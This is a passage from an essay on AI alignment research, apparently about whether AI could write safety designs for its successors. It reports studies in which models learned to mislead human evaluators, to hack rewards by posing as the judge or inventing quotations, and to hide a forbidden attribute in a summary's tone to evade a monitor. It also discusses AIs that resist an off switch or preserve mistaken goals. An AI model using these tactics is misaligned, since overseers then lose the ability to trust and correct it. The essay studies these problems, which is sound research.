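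The proof's assumptions need a different kind of check. The proof may treat certain numbers inside the successor as its beliefs when the successor bases its answers on something else. Or the proof may assume that nobody chose the random numbers used in the successor's training. Leike notes that someone who controls the randomness in training can plant a hidden behaviour in a model without changing anything else. If someone did this, the proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to the system the company built. People can investigate such assumptions by experiment, if they notice them.

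People have to judge whether the property is the right one. A successor that never says anything it believes false can still mislead its operators by telling them only the truths that support its plan. The company could forbid that as well, but it would then have to define "mislead". One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's 2022 essays, argued that formal methods help less than people hope because only an informal argument can show that a formal concept matches what people care about, and people are easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws.

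Checking that a safety design's conclusion follows from its assumptions is clearly easier than writing the design. It is much less certain that checking the assumptions and the choice of property is easier, and these are where a design is most likely to go wrong unnoticed.

### How many approved designs are sound

In the earlier example, one in 100 designs was sound, but sound designs may be much rarer. Suppose an AI writes a million designs. One in 10,000 is sound, which makes 100. Another 1,000 are unsound but convincing, and the rest are obviously bad. If the reviewers approve 99 per cent of the sound designs, half of the unsound but convincing ones and none of the rest, they approve 599 designs, of which 99, or about 17 per cent, are sound.

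Approving the one sound design they missed would hardly change this figure. If they instead approved only 5 per cent of the convincing unsound designs, they would approve 149 designs, of which about 66 per cent would be sound.

Leike concluded in the LessWrong discussion that rejecting bad designs matters much more than accepting every good one, because a company can replace lost good designs by using more computing power to generate others. Suppose much stricter reviewers approve only 20 per cent of the sound designs and 1 per cent of the convincing unsound ones. They approve 20 sound designs and 10 unsound ones. Their approvals are about as reliable as those from the review with a 5 per cent error rate, but they reject 80 sound designs.

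Even then, a third of the approved designs are unsound, and the company may get only one chance to build a successor safely. More reviews would help if the reviewers made independent mistakes. If a design had to pass five such reviews, each with the original error rates, about 95 sound designs and 31 unsound ones would pass, so 75 per cent of the approved designs would be sound. If all five reviewers missed the same flaws, the extra reviews would not catch any more unsound designs.

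Another commenter used far more pessimistic numbers. He imagined 2^200 proposals that look promising to a reviewer, of which 2^100 are correct. If an AI picked one of these at random, the chance that the proposal was correct would be 1 in 2^100, and selecting further for proposals that look promising would not help. He made these numbers up, and an AI does not pick proposals at random. But the example shows that the chance of getting a correct proposal depends on what the AI tends to write as well as on the skill of its reviewers.

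### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that evaluating work is not easier than generating it when Goodhart's law is the main problem. A defender of the principle replied that this depends on the field. The defender said people can recognise good work in mathematics, physics and computer science far more easily than they can produce it, and placed alignment somewhere between those fields and ones that rest on complicated judgements.

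Wentworth thought checking was easy in those fields because people have found robust mathematical definitions of what they study, while alignment has none yet. The defender answered that good definitions are also easier to recognise than to invent. That is often true, but recognising them can take a long time. A third participant gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Nobody has proved even now that it is secure, and he guessed that designing it took about a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a good cipher has to resist.

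Wentworth also argued that, because soundness is a complicated requirement, only an exponentially small fraction of the designs that look good are sound. The defender pointed out that this applies equally to designs written by people, who nevertheless sometimes produce good ones. Wentworth replied that people know something about how they reached their own ideas, and that they find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than to fake a result. An AI might think so differently from people that it would find it easier to invent a plausible train of thought than to follow one.

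The counting argument wrongly implies that better reviewers hardly matter until they are almost perfect. In the screening example, reducing the error rate from 50 to 5 per cent made a large difference. A review's reliability depends on whether an AI can pass it more easily by writing a sound design or by fooling the reviewer. The defender thought that fooling people is obviously easier when the evaluation is short, but that doing good work rapidly becomes easier when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics.

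Leike also defends his premise by arguing that if people cannot recognise a good design, they will not recognise one written by a person either, so alignment research would be in trouble even without AI. His critics replied that people's proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking secure while being insecure. Reviewers also rely on their colleagues' good intentions. One participant therefore suggested training AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for approval. This would remove most of the pressure to fool reviewers, but it would also tend to limit the AI to the kind of work people already do.

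### Flaws that appear only in use

Some flaws do not show up in any check people can make beforehand. Leike discusses an imagined AI that predicts biological processes extremely well but cannot explain them. It designs a drug, which people test in trials, but the trials cannot detect a side effect that appears long after they end. Similarly, a safety design may work in every test because its flaw appears only once the successor is more capable, or has opportunities its developers never gave it.

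Leike argues that people should reject any work that comes without evidence they can evaluate, even if it might be correct. They may then have to use a less efficient method that they understand, or do the work themselves. This is a good policy for an unexplained line of code, where a reviewer can see that the explanation is missing. It is less useful for the drug, because the trials provide evidence and all of it is favourable. Leike also wants people to keep evaluating AI systems after deployment. That would expose some late failures, but people could correct those failures only if the system still let them.

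Leike says that deliberately deceptive work from an AI may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. If people fear that a program could break out of its test environment, they cannot test it by running it, and he thinks it might then be easier to write the program again than to find the hidden flaw.

### Models that learned to convince their evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can make wrong answers harder to catch even when nobody intends it. The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The experiment used two small language models, one for questions about long texts and one for programming problems. People judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for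 each question and ten minutes for each program, and they could write and run their own tests.

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, although those answers were barely more accurate. The researchers also measured how often evaluators approved wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
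|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the later answers, spending slightly longer on the programs and writing slightly more tests. But the question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

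In the screening example, raising the error rate from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent would reduce the share of approved designs that are sound from 25 to 17 per cent. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that almost perfectly detects wrong programs from a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code. The method did little better than chance on programs from their own model.

The evaluators had little time, and the reward for programming was crude. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests. The researchers chose these because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. This supports the view that the problem comes from what is rewarded, not from training itself.

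Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw a similar pattern at Google DeepMind with stronger models and an AI judge. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert remarks posing as the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training about 90 per cent of its answers contained them. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

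### Debate

Leike thought that people without help would probably not catch every bad design. He was more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people can evaluate designs better than they can write them when AI helps with both. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge work they could not judge unaided, often with AI help.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who wins. Each AI is rewarded for winning, so it has reason to expose its opponent's errors. The judge only has to decide between the arguments, not solve the problem.

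Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the calculation step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that uses a standard library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the debate by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the program.

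The theory behind debate treats it as a game between computers. A judge with limited computing power who reads a single proof can check solutions to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two debaters of unlimited power, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a very small part of the debate, even for complex problems.

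These guarantees assume that the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument and that the judge is right about the final point of the debate. Real debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest one can divide a false argument into many difficult claims, so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has arisen without prompting in experiments. For example, a debater might claim that a very large number is prime. Its opponent may know from a statistical test that the claim is false, but be unable to name a factor.

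### Dividing the work into parts

People can also divide a task until each part is small enough to judge. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike favoured, a person evaluates difficult work with help from AI assistants. One assistant might look for errors in a design's code, and another for situations that its tests leave out. People evaluate each assistant's work as a smaller task, again with help if they need it. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, a model's criticisms helped people find 50 per cent more flaws, though the task was not hard for people even without help. In the same research, larger models wrote better criticisms but also produced work that was harder to criticise.

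The person at the top has to judge whether the parts together establish that the design is safe. If people judge every part correctly and the parts cover everything that matters, the conclusion is sound. But two components can each work alone and cause harm together, and a list of parts may omit their interaction. Small chances of error also add up. If an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true and each is 99.9 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 90 per cent, falling to about 37 per cent if each is 99 per cent likely.

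Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to deal with obfuscated arguments by having two AIs debate an answer in parts. One AI, the prover, breaks its answer into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. The estimator can respond to a confusing argument without finding the mistake in it, by giving low probabilities to many claims. The prover loses if it cannot show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

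An honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of its claims do not greatly affect the conclusion. The chain of 100 claims is unstable. The method will reject such an argument even if it is correct. This is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but it might exclude every argument available for a particular design.

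These results are theorems with no accompanying experiment, and they assume that people answer simple questions correctly. If people share a mistaken idea of what makes an AI safe, an honest debater has no advantage in a debate that ends with a question about that idea.

### What debate has achieved in experiments

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this with a version in which the stronger model defended its answer without a critic.

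Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising a combined measure of the judge's accuracy by about 14 to 16 points with the main instructions. It had no effect in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but these conditions make sense. An AI critic might easily know more than people about a safety design, but for debate to help, people would also have to be able to check its claims.

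In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the screening example, a ten-point drop, from 50 to 40 per cent, would raise the share of approved designs that are sound from 17 to only 20 per cent. Safety designs may differ from programming problems, but the review would have to improve far more to reach an error rate of 5 per cent.

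Kenton and colleagues used debate during training. In their main experiment, one model learned to play both a solver, which answered mathematics problems, and a critic, which tried to convince a weaker judge that the answer was wrong. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and rewarding correct answers directly.

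Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more to a company training an AI to write safety designs than the two extra points, because the company has no answer key for judging when to stop. Without a word limit, however, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms, because the judge mistook length for quality. The researchers prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations. Letting the solver reply helped to protect the weaker judge, though the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

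The judges in these two studies were AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 participants across their experiments. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve. When groups cast weighted votes after a debate, accuracy reached 65.3 per cent.

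Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, which is encouraging because about half the participants began with a wrong idea of the subject. But individual judges did only modestly better than the 50 per cent they would have got by guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance.

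People are also influenced by how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. On average, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But an AI rewarded for winning debates would also keep the tactics that sway judges.

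Weak judges may do better with methods that are less adversarial than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus that the judge could verify. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average, but two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. A consensus is easier to follow, but both AIs may make the same mistake.

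How much any of these methods helps depends on how far the AI is ahead of its judge. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI became stronger.

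## Other ways of stating the goal

As an AI becomes more capable than its reviewers, they catch fewer problems, and its goal matters more. Researchers have therefore looked for goals that do less harm when an AI pursues them hard. Some proposals have the AI aim for what people would want if they understood more, or treat its goal as something it still has to learn. Others would limit how hard it searches, or reward it for steps that people approve of instead of for results.

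### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes the most ambitious proposal, a form of indirect specification in which programmers describe how to work out the goal instead of writing it down.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request, but Yudkowsky argues that Fred's "volition" is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI could extrapolate this by starting with a model of Fred's mind, adding the missing fact and predicting his new choice. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to everyone. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree.

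If an AI judged safety designs this way, it would gain nothing by fooling a reviewer. A flaw the reviewer overlooked would still count against the design, because the reviewer would object if they knew about it.

Yudkowsky then imagines asking Fred's volition, "What should the code of a Friendly AI look like?" Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Some of his present wishes apply, since he would not want anyone to build an AI that covers the solar system in paperclips. But before he could write the code, he would need years of education and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Small accidents along the way would produce different Freds, who would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them.

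The programmers therefore have to define the extrapolation by deciding what the imagined Fred learns, which of his hopes for himself come true, and how much he can change before his answer stops being Fred's. Suppose he would approve a design if he studied engineering before history, but reject it if he studied them in the reverse order. Whoever sets the order then determines the answer, although the program will report it as Fred's. Yudkowsky points out that calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's volition does not make it one. A program that replaced Fred with a potted plant and read his wishes from its waving leaves could be given the same name.

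Yudkowsky conceded that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," but argued that the programmers needed only a satisfactory first procedure, which they could adjust for years. They would then use it to work out which procedure people would prefer, and it would replace itself with that one. He also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes proved too contradictory or unpredictable to extrapolate, a young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

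These precautions work when the first procedure gives no clear answer, but they do little if it confidently gives a wrong one, because nothing would prompt the AI to stop. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that different satisfactory procedures might reach different final answers, so the programmers' first choice could have permanent effects. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he described the plan as a way for programmers to avoid imposing their own values. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that a goal defined this indirectly is still one its designers chose.

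### Keeping the AI unsure of its goal

Assistance games start from the assumption that nobody can write the goal down correctly. A person and an AI both try to get what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the AI treats the person's behaviour as evidence of it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small game of this kind to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off.

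The robot is considering an action with an unknown value *U* to the person. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the action is to build a successor from a certain safety design. Building it is worth 10 if the design is sound and −10 if not, and the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the design is sound. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, they will stop the robot whenever the design is unsound, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 more by leaving the switch alone, even though it has no rule about obedience.

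In general, with a person who always judges correctly, the robot's gain from waiting over its next-best option is the smaller of

E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0) and E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0).

These are 6 and 4 in the example. The gain is never negative, but it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. People also make mistakes, so the last column of this table shows the value of waiting for someone who is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether the design is sound or not.

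| Robot's probability that the design is sound | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Value of waiting for a judge who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

With these stakes, the robot prefers to wait for the imperfect judge only while its confidence is below 95 per cent. Above that, it expects the person's mistakes to do more harm than its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the person's messages to the robot in more detail and similarly finds that, if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

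This is awkward for the bootstrapping argument, which relies on people judging designs they could not have written. If reviewers are right 70 per cent of the time, a robot with the same stakes will stop waiting for them once it is more than 70 per cent sure, even if it wants what they want. Its makers could make it more uncertain than the evidence supports, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

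The robot might also resolve its doubts without asking permission. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the only new information it can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Critics at MIRI use the name "fully updated deference" for the general problem that an AI has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned all it can about what they want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, describes an AI that is supposed to optimise human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has some reason to ask which colour they prefer, but it has no doubts about making paperclips.

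Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI that has learned people's preferences correctly no longer needs to defer. If it has learned them wrongly, they say, its designers should correct the possibilities it started with or how it interpreted the evidence. This is a fair account of the error's source, but people want an off switch partly to protect them from errors they have not found. Suppose the designers give an AI three possible meanings of "safe design", each of which amounts to passing some test. A reviewer who objects that safety means more than passing tests can only make the AI shift its confidence among three wrong goals. The AI may decide that the reviewer is mistaken.

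### Searching less hard

A company may be able to tolerate a flawed criterion if its AI does not search too hard for the highest score. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a precise way to limit the search, called a quantiliser. Its developers choose a probability distribution they trust, such as how likely careful human researchers would be to write each possible design. The AI ranks these designs by score and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*. At *q* = 1 it imitates the researchers, and as *q* approaches zero it comes close to always choosing the highest score.

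Suppose the researchers would write design *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and the design does harm *c*(*a*) that the score leaves out. This harm can be zero but not negative. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction *q* and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/*q* so that they add up to 1. It therefore picks *a* with a probability of at most *p*(*a*)/*q*, and its expected harm is at most

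Σ [*p*(*a*)/*q*] × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The last sum is the expected harm of a design drawn from the trusted distribution, so the quantiliser can do at most 1/*q* times as much harm on average, or 100 times as much when *q* = 0.01. If one human design in a million has a hidden weakness that would let the successor escape control, the quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a design. This holds even if all such designs score near the top, in which case an AI that always took the highest score might choose one every time. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on harm can achieve a higher expected score.

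Best-of-*n* sampling, which OpenAI used in its experiments on reward models, has a similar limit. A particular design is at most *n* times as likely to appear among *n* draws as in a single draw, so choosing the best of 100 also multiplies the expected harm by at most 100. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a setting that moves the choice smoothly between the original distribution and the highest-scoring outputs.

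In the earlier model of imperfect reviewers, the highest-scoring of a million designs had an expected quality of 3.44 when the errors were normally distributed, but only 0.003 when the errors were heavy-tailed. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 gets about 1.88 with normal errors, a drop of nearly half. With heavy-tailed errors it gets about 0.2, which is still low but much better than choosing the highest-scoring design.

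The guarantee depends on the quality of the distribution. If 99 per cent of the designs that researchers write are unsound, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could choose an unsound design every time without violating the bound. MIRI described the choice of distribution as one of the method's main weaknesses. The guarantee is more useful against strange or malicious flaws, which human researchers rarely put into their work, than against their usual mistakes.

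The same arithmetic also limits how much a quantiliser can help with bootstrapping, which needs an AI to write designs that people cannot. If only one human design in a million is sound, the quantiliser will find a sound one at most once in 10,000 tries. At the cautious extreme it draws a single sample, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that an AI that copies one action of a good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

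A defender could answer that people need only somewhat better work than they usually produce. Research that a good team manages one day in a hundred would be valuable if an AI could do it every day. But the guarantee weakens when the AI makes many choices. Suppose it writes three parts of a design separately, each with *q* = 0.01, and one combination of parts is dangerous. That combination can be up to 100³, or a million, times as likely as in the researchers' own work.

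The bound also assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only do harm. *when to use quantilization* considers other cases. If the hidden harm has a fixed limit, always taking the highest score may be better. If hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee. The paper's author thought the last case fitted a fully general, autonomous AI, whose actions could affect the distant future in complicated ways.

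An AI that accepts a good-enough result might still build another AI that maximises, since that is an effective way to get a good-enough result. MIRI answered that a quantiliser will rarely do this if handing decisions to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. This is less reassuring for an AI asked to write safety designs than for one asked to cure cancer, because researchers' designs are themselves plans for building an AI, and some may describe a maximiser.

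### Approving steps instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to stop AI systems from learning harmful multi-step plans. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a kind of process-based supervision, in which developers reward the steps of an AI's work as well as, or instead of, its final result.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to choose actions partly for the rewards that follow later. An AI that writes tests and then writes a program to pass them can therefore learn to write easy tests, because they lead to a higher reward for the program. Rewarding the tests separately does not remove this incentive as long as the later reward still counts. With MONA, training adjusts each step to maximise only

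immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be for the rest of the task. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps. It gains nothing from preparing a trick that will pay off later unless the preparation also wins approval.

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tried this on the testing problem with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. They asked the model for ten tests and rewarded it if the tests were valid and correct, without checking how much of the problem they covered. They then rewarded the model according to how many of those tests its program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It received high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that it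 had not seen. The model trained with MONA received lower rewards and wrote better programs, although the researchers scored both models the same way. They had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the result less representative of normal use.

In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, but cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

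The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but called the same figures worrying when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". The MONA model scored about as well as an AI could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

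The last experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The AI got 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The task was supposed to end when the camera detected the first box going in. An AI that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and score twice, but the MONA version did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA version had to plan further ahead to do well, but they could still find a planning distance at which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

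The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval of a summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model in training again learned to signal nationality through tone, because this led the copy to the rewarded decision. An overseer must therefore judge in advance whether a step looks sensible, without seeing its results, which would be very helpful evidence if the AI could not manipulate them.

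For safety designs, the main difficulty is the size of each step. If a company asks for a complete design and judges it once, the whole task is a single step, and MONA changes nothing because the AI still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that the design is good. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot stop such single-step tricks, and advise developers to divide the work into the largest steps that people can evaluate accurately. A company could ask for a statement of assumptions, then an argument for each one, and then the design, but reviewers would still need to recognise bad assumptions.

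MONA may also prevent an AI from learning its best ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that an AI trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. A safety design that humans could not invent might also depend on a step that looks wrong to them.

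Farquhar and colleagues reply that people can often recognise a useful step they would not have thought of, so an AI trained with MONA could still outperform them. Overseers could also put a great deal of effort into one approval, even commissioning a research project. The Go example is a poor guide to safety because the rules of Go settle who has won, so a surprising move that wins really was good. When a surprising safety design scores well, people cannot tell whether it is brilliant or exploits a fault in the scoring. It seems reasonable to give up some brilliant designs to avoid those that exploit such faults, at least when a mistake could be irreversible. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for present systems and recommended better monitoring first.

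### Whether a safe design is a smaller target

All these methods are easier to apply to a document than to everything an AI does, which is one reason to think "write a safe design" is a narrower goal than "be safe". A request for a design ends when the AI delivers it, whereas a request to be safe covers the AI's conduct for as long as it runs, including in situations nobody has listed. People can build a trusted distribution from papers researchers have already written, but they have no record of safe conduct by systems far more capable than themselves. They can also approve a design one section at a time.

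The AI that writes the design, like any limited helper, may not need to share all of its makers' values. The proposal for extrapolated volition relied on a similar hope, that a rough first procedure could find a much better one.

The opposing view is that asking for a safe design is a larger problem than asking an AI to "be safe", because it includes the original problem and adds a problem of prediction. A design is safe only if the system that people build from it is safe. To score the design, somebody needs a standard for how that system should behave in every situation it will meet, which "be safe" left undefined. They also need to predict the system's behaviour from the document. Fred, for example, would have to answer a question about everything he values in order to answer one about an AI's code, even though the question about code sounds narrower.

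I think the first argument is right that the request is easier for the AI that does the writing, and the second is right that setting the standard for what counts as safe is still as hard for people.

How much people have to specify depends on what they want to build. If the successor will only check mathematical proofs on a computer with no network connection, they may only need to require that it never accept an invalid proof. People could write that standard, and probably the design as well. If the successor will run a company's AI research, the standard has to cover how it treats people, what it does with money and computing power, and what it builds next. People most need help designing systems like this, but asking an AI for the design does least to reduce what they have to specify. The request is most useful for systems between these extremes, which are hard to design but limited enough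 that people can still say what safe behaviour would be.

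## Whether a safety design survives the system's rewriting of itself

Even a sound safety design describes only one system. If that system improves itself, it will soon run code its designers never saw, and the design will protect people only if each new version keeps it. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, asked whether people could be sure that such a system would still behave as they intended after many generations.

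To judge whether its safety design will survive a rewrite, a system has to reason about its successor in general terms, because it cannot simulate the successor in full. The successor is worth building because it will find actions that the present system would not, and a system that could predict all those actions would not need a successor. Deep Blue's programmers reasoned in general terms when they concluded from the way the program searched that it was trying to win. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this kind of reasoning about a successor "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced. According to Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection*, theories of Vingean reflection make claims about all of a successor's actions at once, without naming particular ones.

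*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that arguments for one safety property persisting usually rely on other properties, which must persist too. For example, a design might require the system to get a person's permission before it does anything risky. A new version could keep this rule word for word but stop asking, because the rewrite changed how it estimates risk.

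### Why a system would protect its goal

A system has a reason to keep its present goals each time it rewrites itself, which is called goal-content integrity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who would alter it to enjoy burning them. A future in which the agent burns books is terrible by its present goal, so it has strong reason to prevent the change.

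The same reasoning leads an AI to preserve a mistaken goal. Suppose a company's AI has come to value reviewers' approval. It expects 900 approvals if its successor shares that goal, but only 300 if its successor values soundness, because that successor would withdraw many designs the reviewers would have passed. The AI judges both successors by its current goal, so it chooses the one that values approval. An AI that values soundness would likewise choose a successor that values soundness, and neither choice depends on whether the goal is the one the AI's makers wanted.

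Goal protection therefore helps people only if they get the goal right before it becomes fixed, or if the goal includes letting them correct it. Demski and colleagues describe a correctable AI as one that does not want to interfere with people modifying it, whether by preventing the change, encouraging it or manipulating them. But this attitude also has to survive every rewrite, and a system whose main goal is something else has reason to leave it out of the next version.

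Omohundro also predicted that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which give each outcome a numerical value. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will spend resources on each exchange and end up where it started, so a system that looks for waste will eventually detect these circular preferences.

A model trained on many kinds of feedback may well have conflicting aims, such as helping users and refusing dangerous requests. If it resolved the conflict while rewriting itself, it might do so in a way its makers would reject. The argument that a system will protect its goals gives no assurance at this stage, because the system does not yet have a single goal to protect. Omohundro's prediction is theoretical, though, and a system might leave a conflict alone if removing it took more resources than it saved.

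### A system that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a mathematical version of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that share its important properties and build more of the same kind, like identical tiles covering a floor. The agent in the paper takes an action only after proving that the action meets its goal, and it tries to build a successor that does the same. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that to trust this successor, the agent must be able to prove that whatever the successor concludes will be true.

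Suppose a safety design tells a system to take an action *b* only after finding a proof in *T* that *b* is safe. *T* is a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and it includes ordinary arithmetic. The system wants to install a new version that finds proofs much faster but follows the same rule with the same theory. Approving this version looks easy, since it will have a proof of safety for everything it does. The system would reason as follows:

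1. The new version will do *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe. The system can see this from the new version's code.
2. If *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
3. So anything the new version does will be safe.

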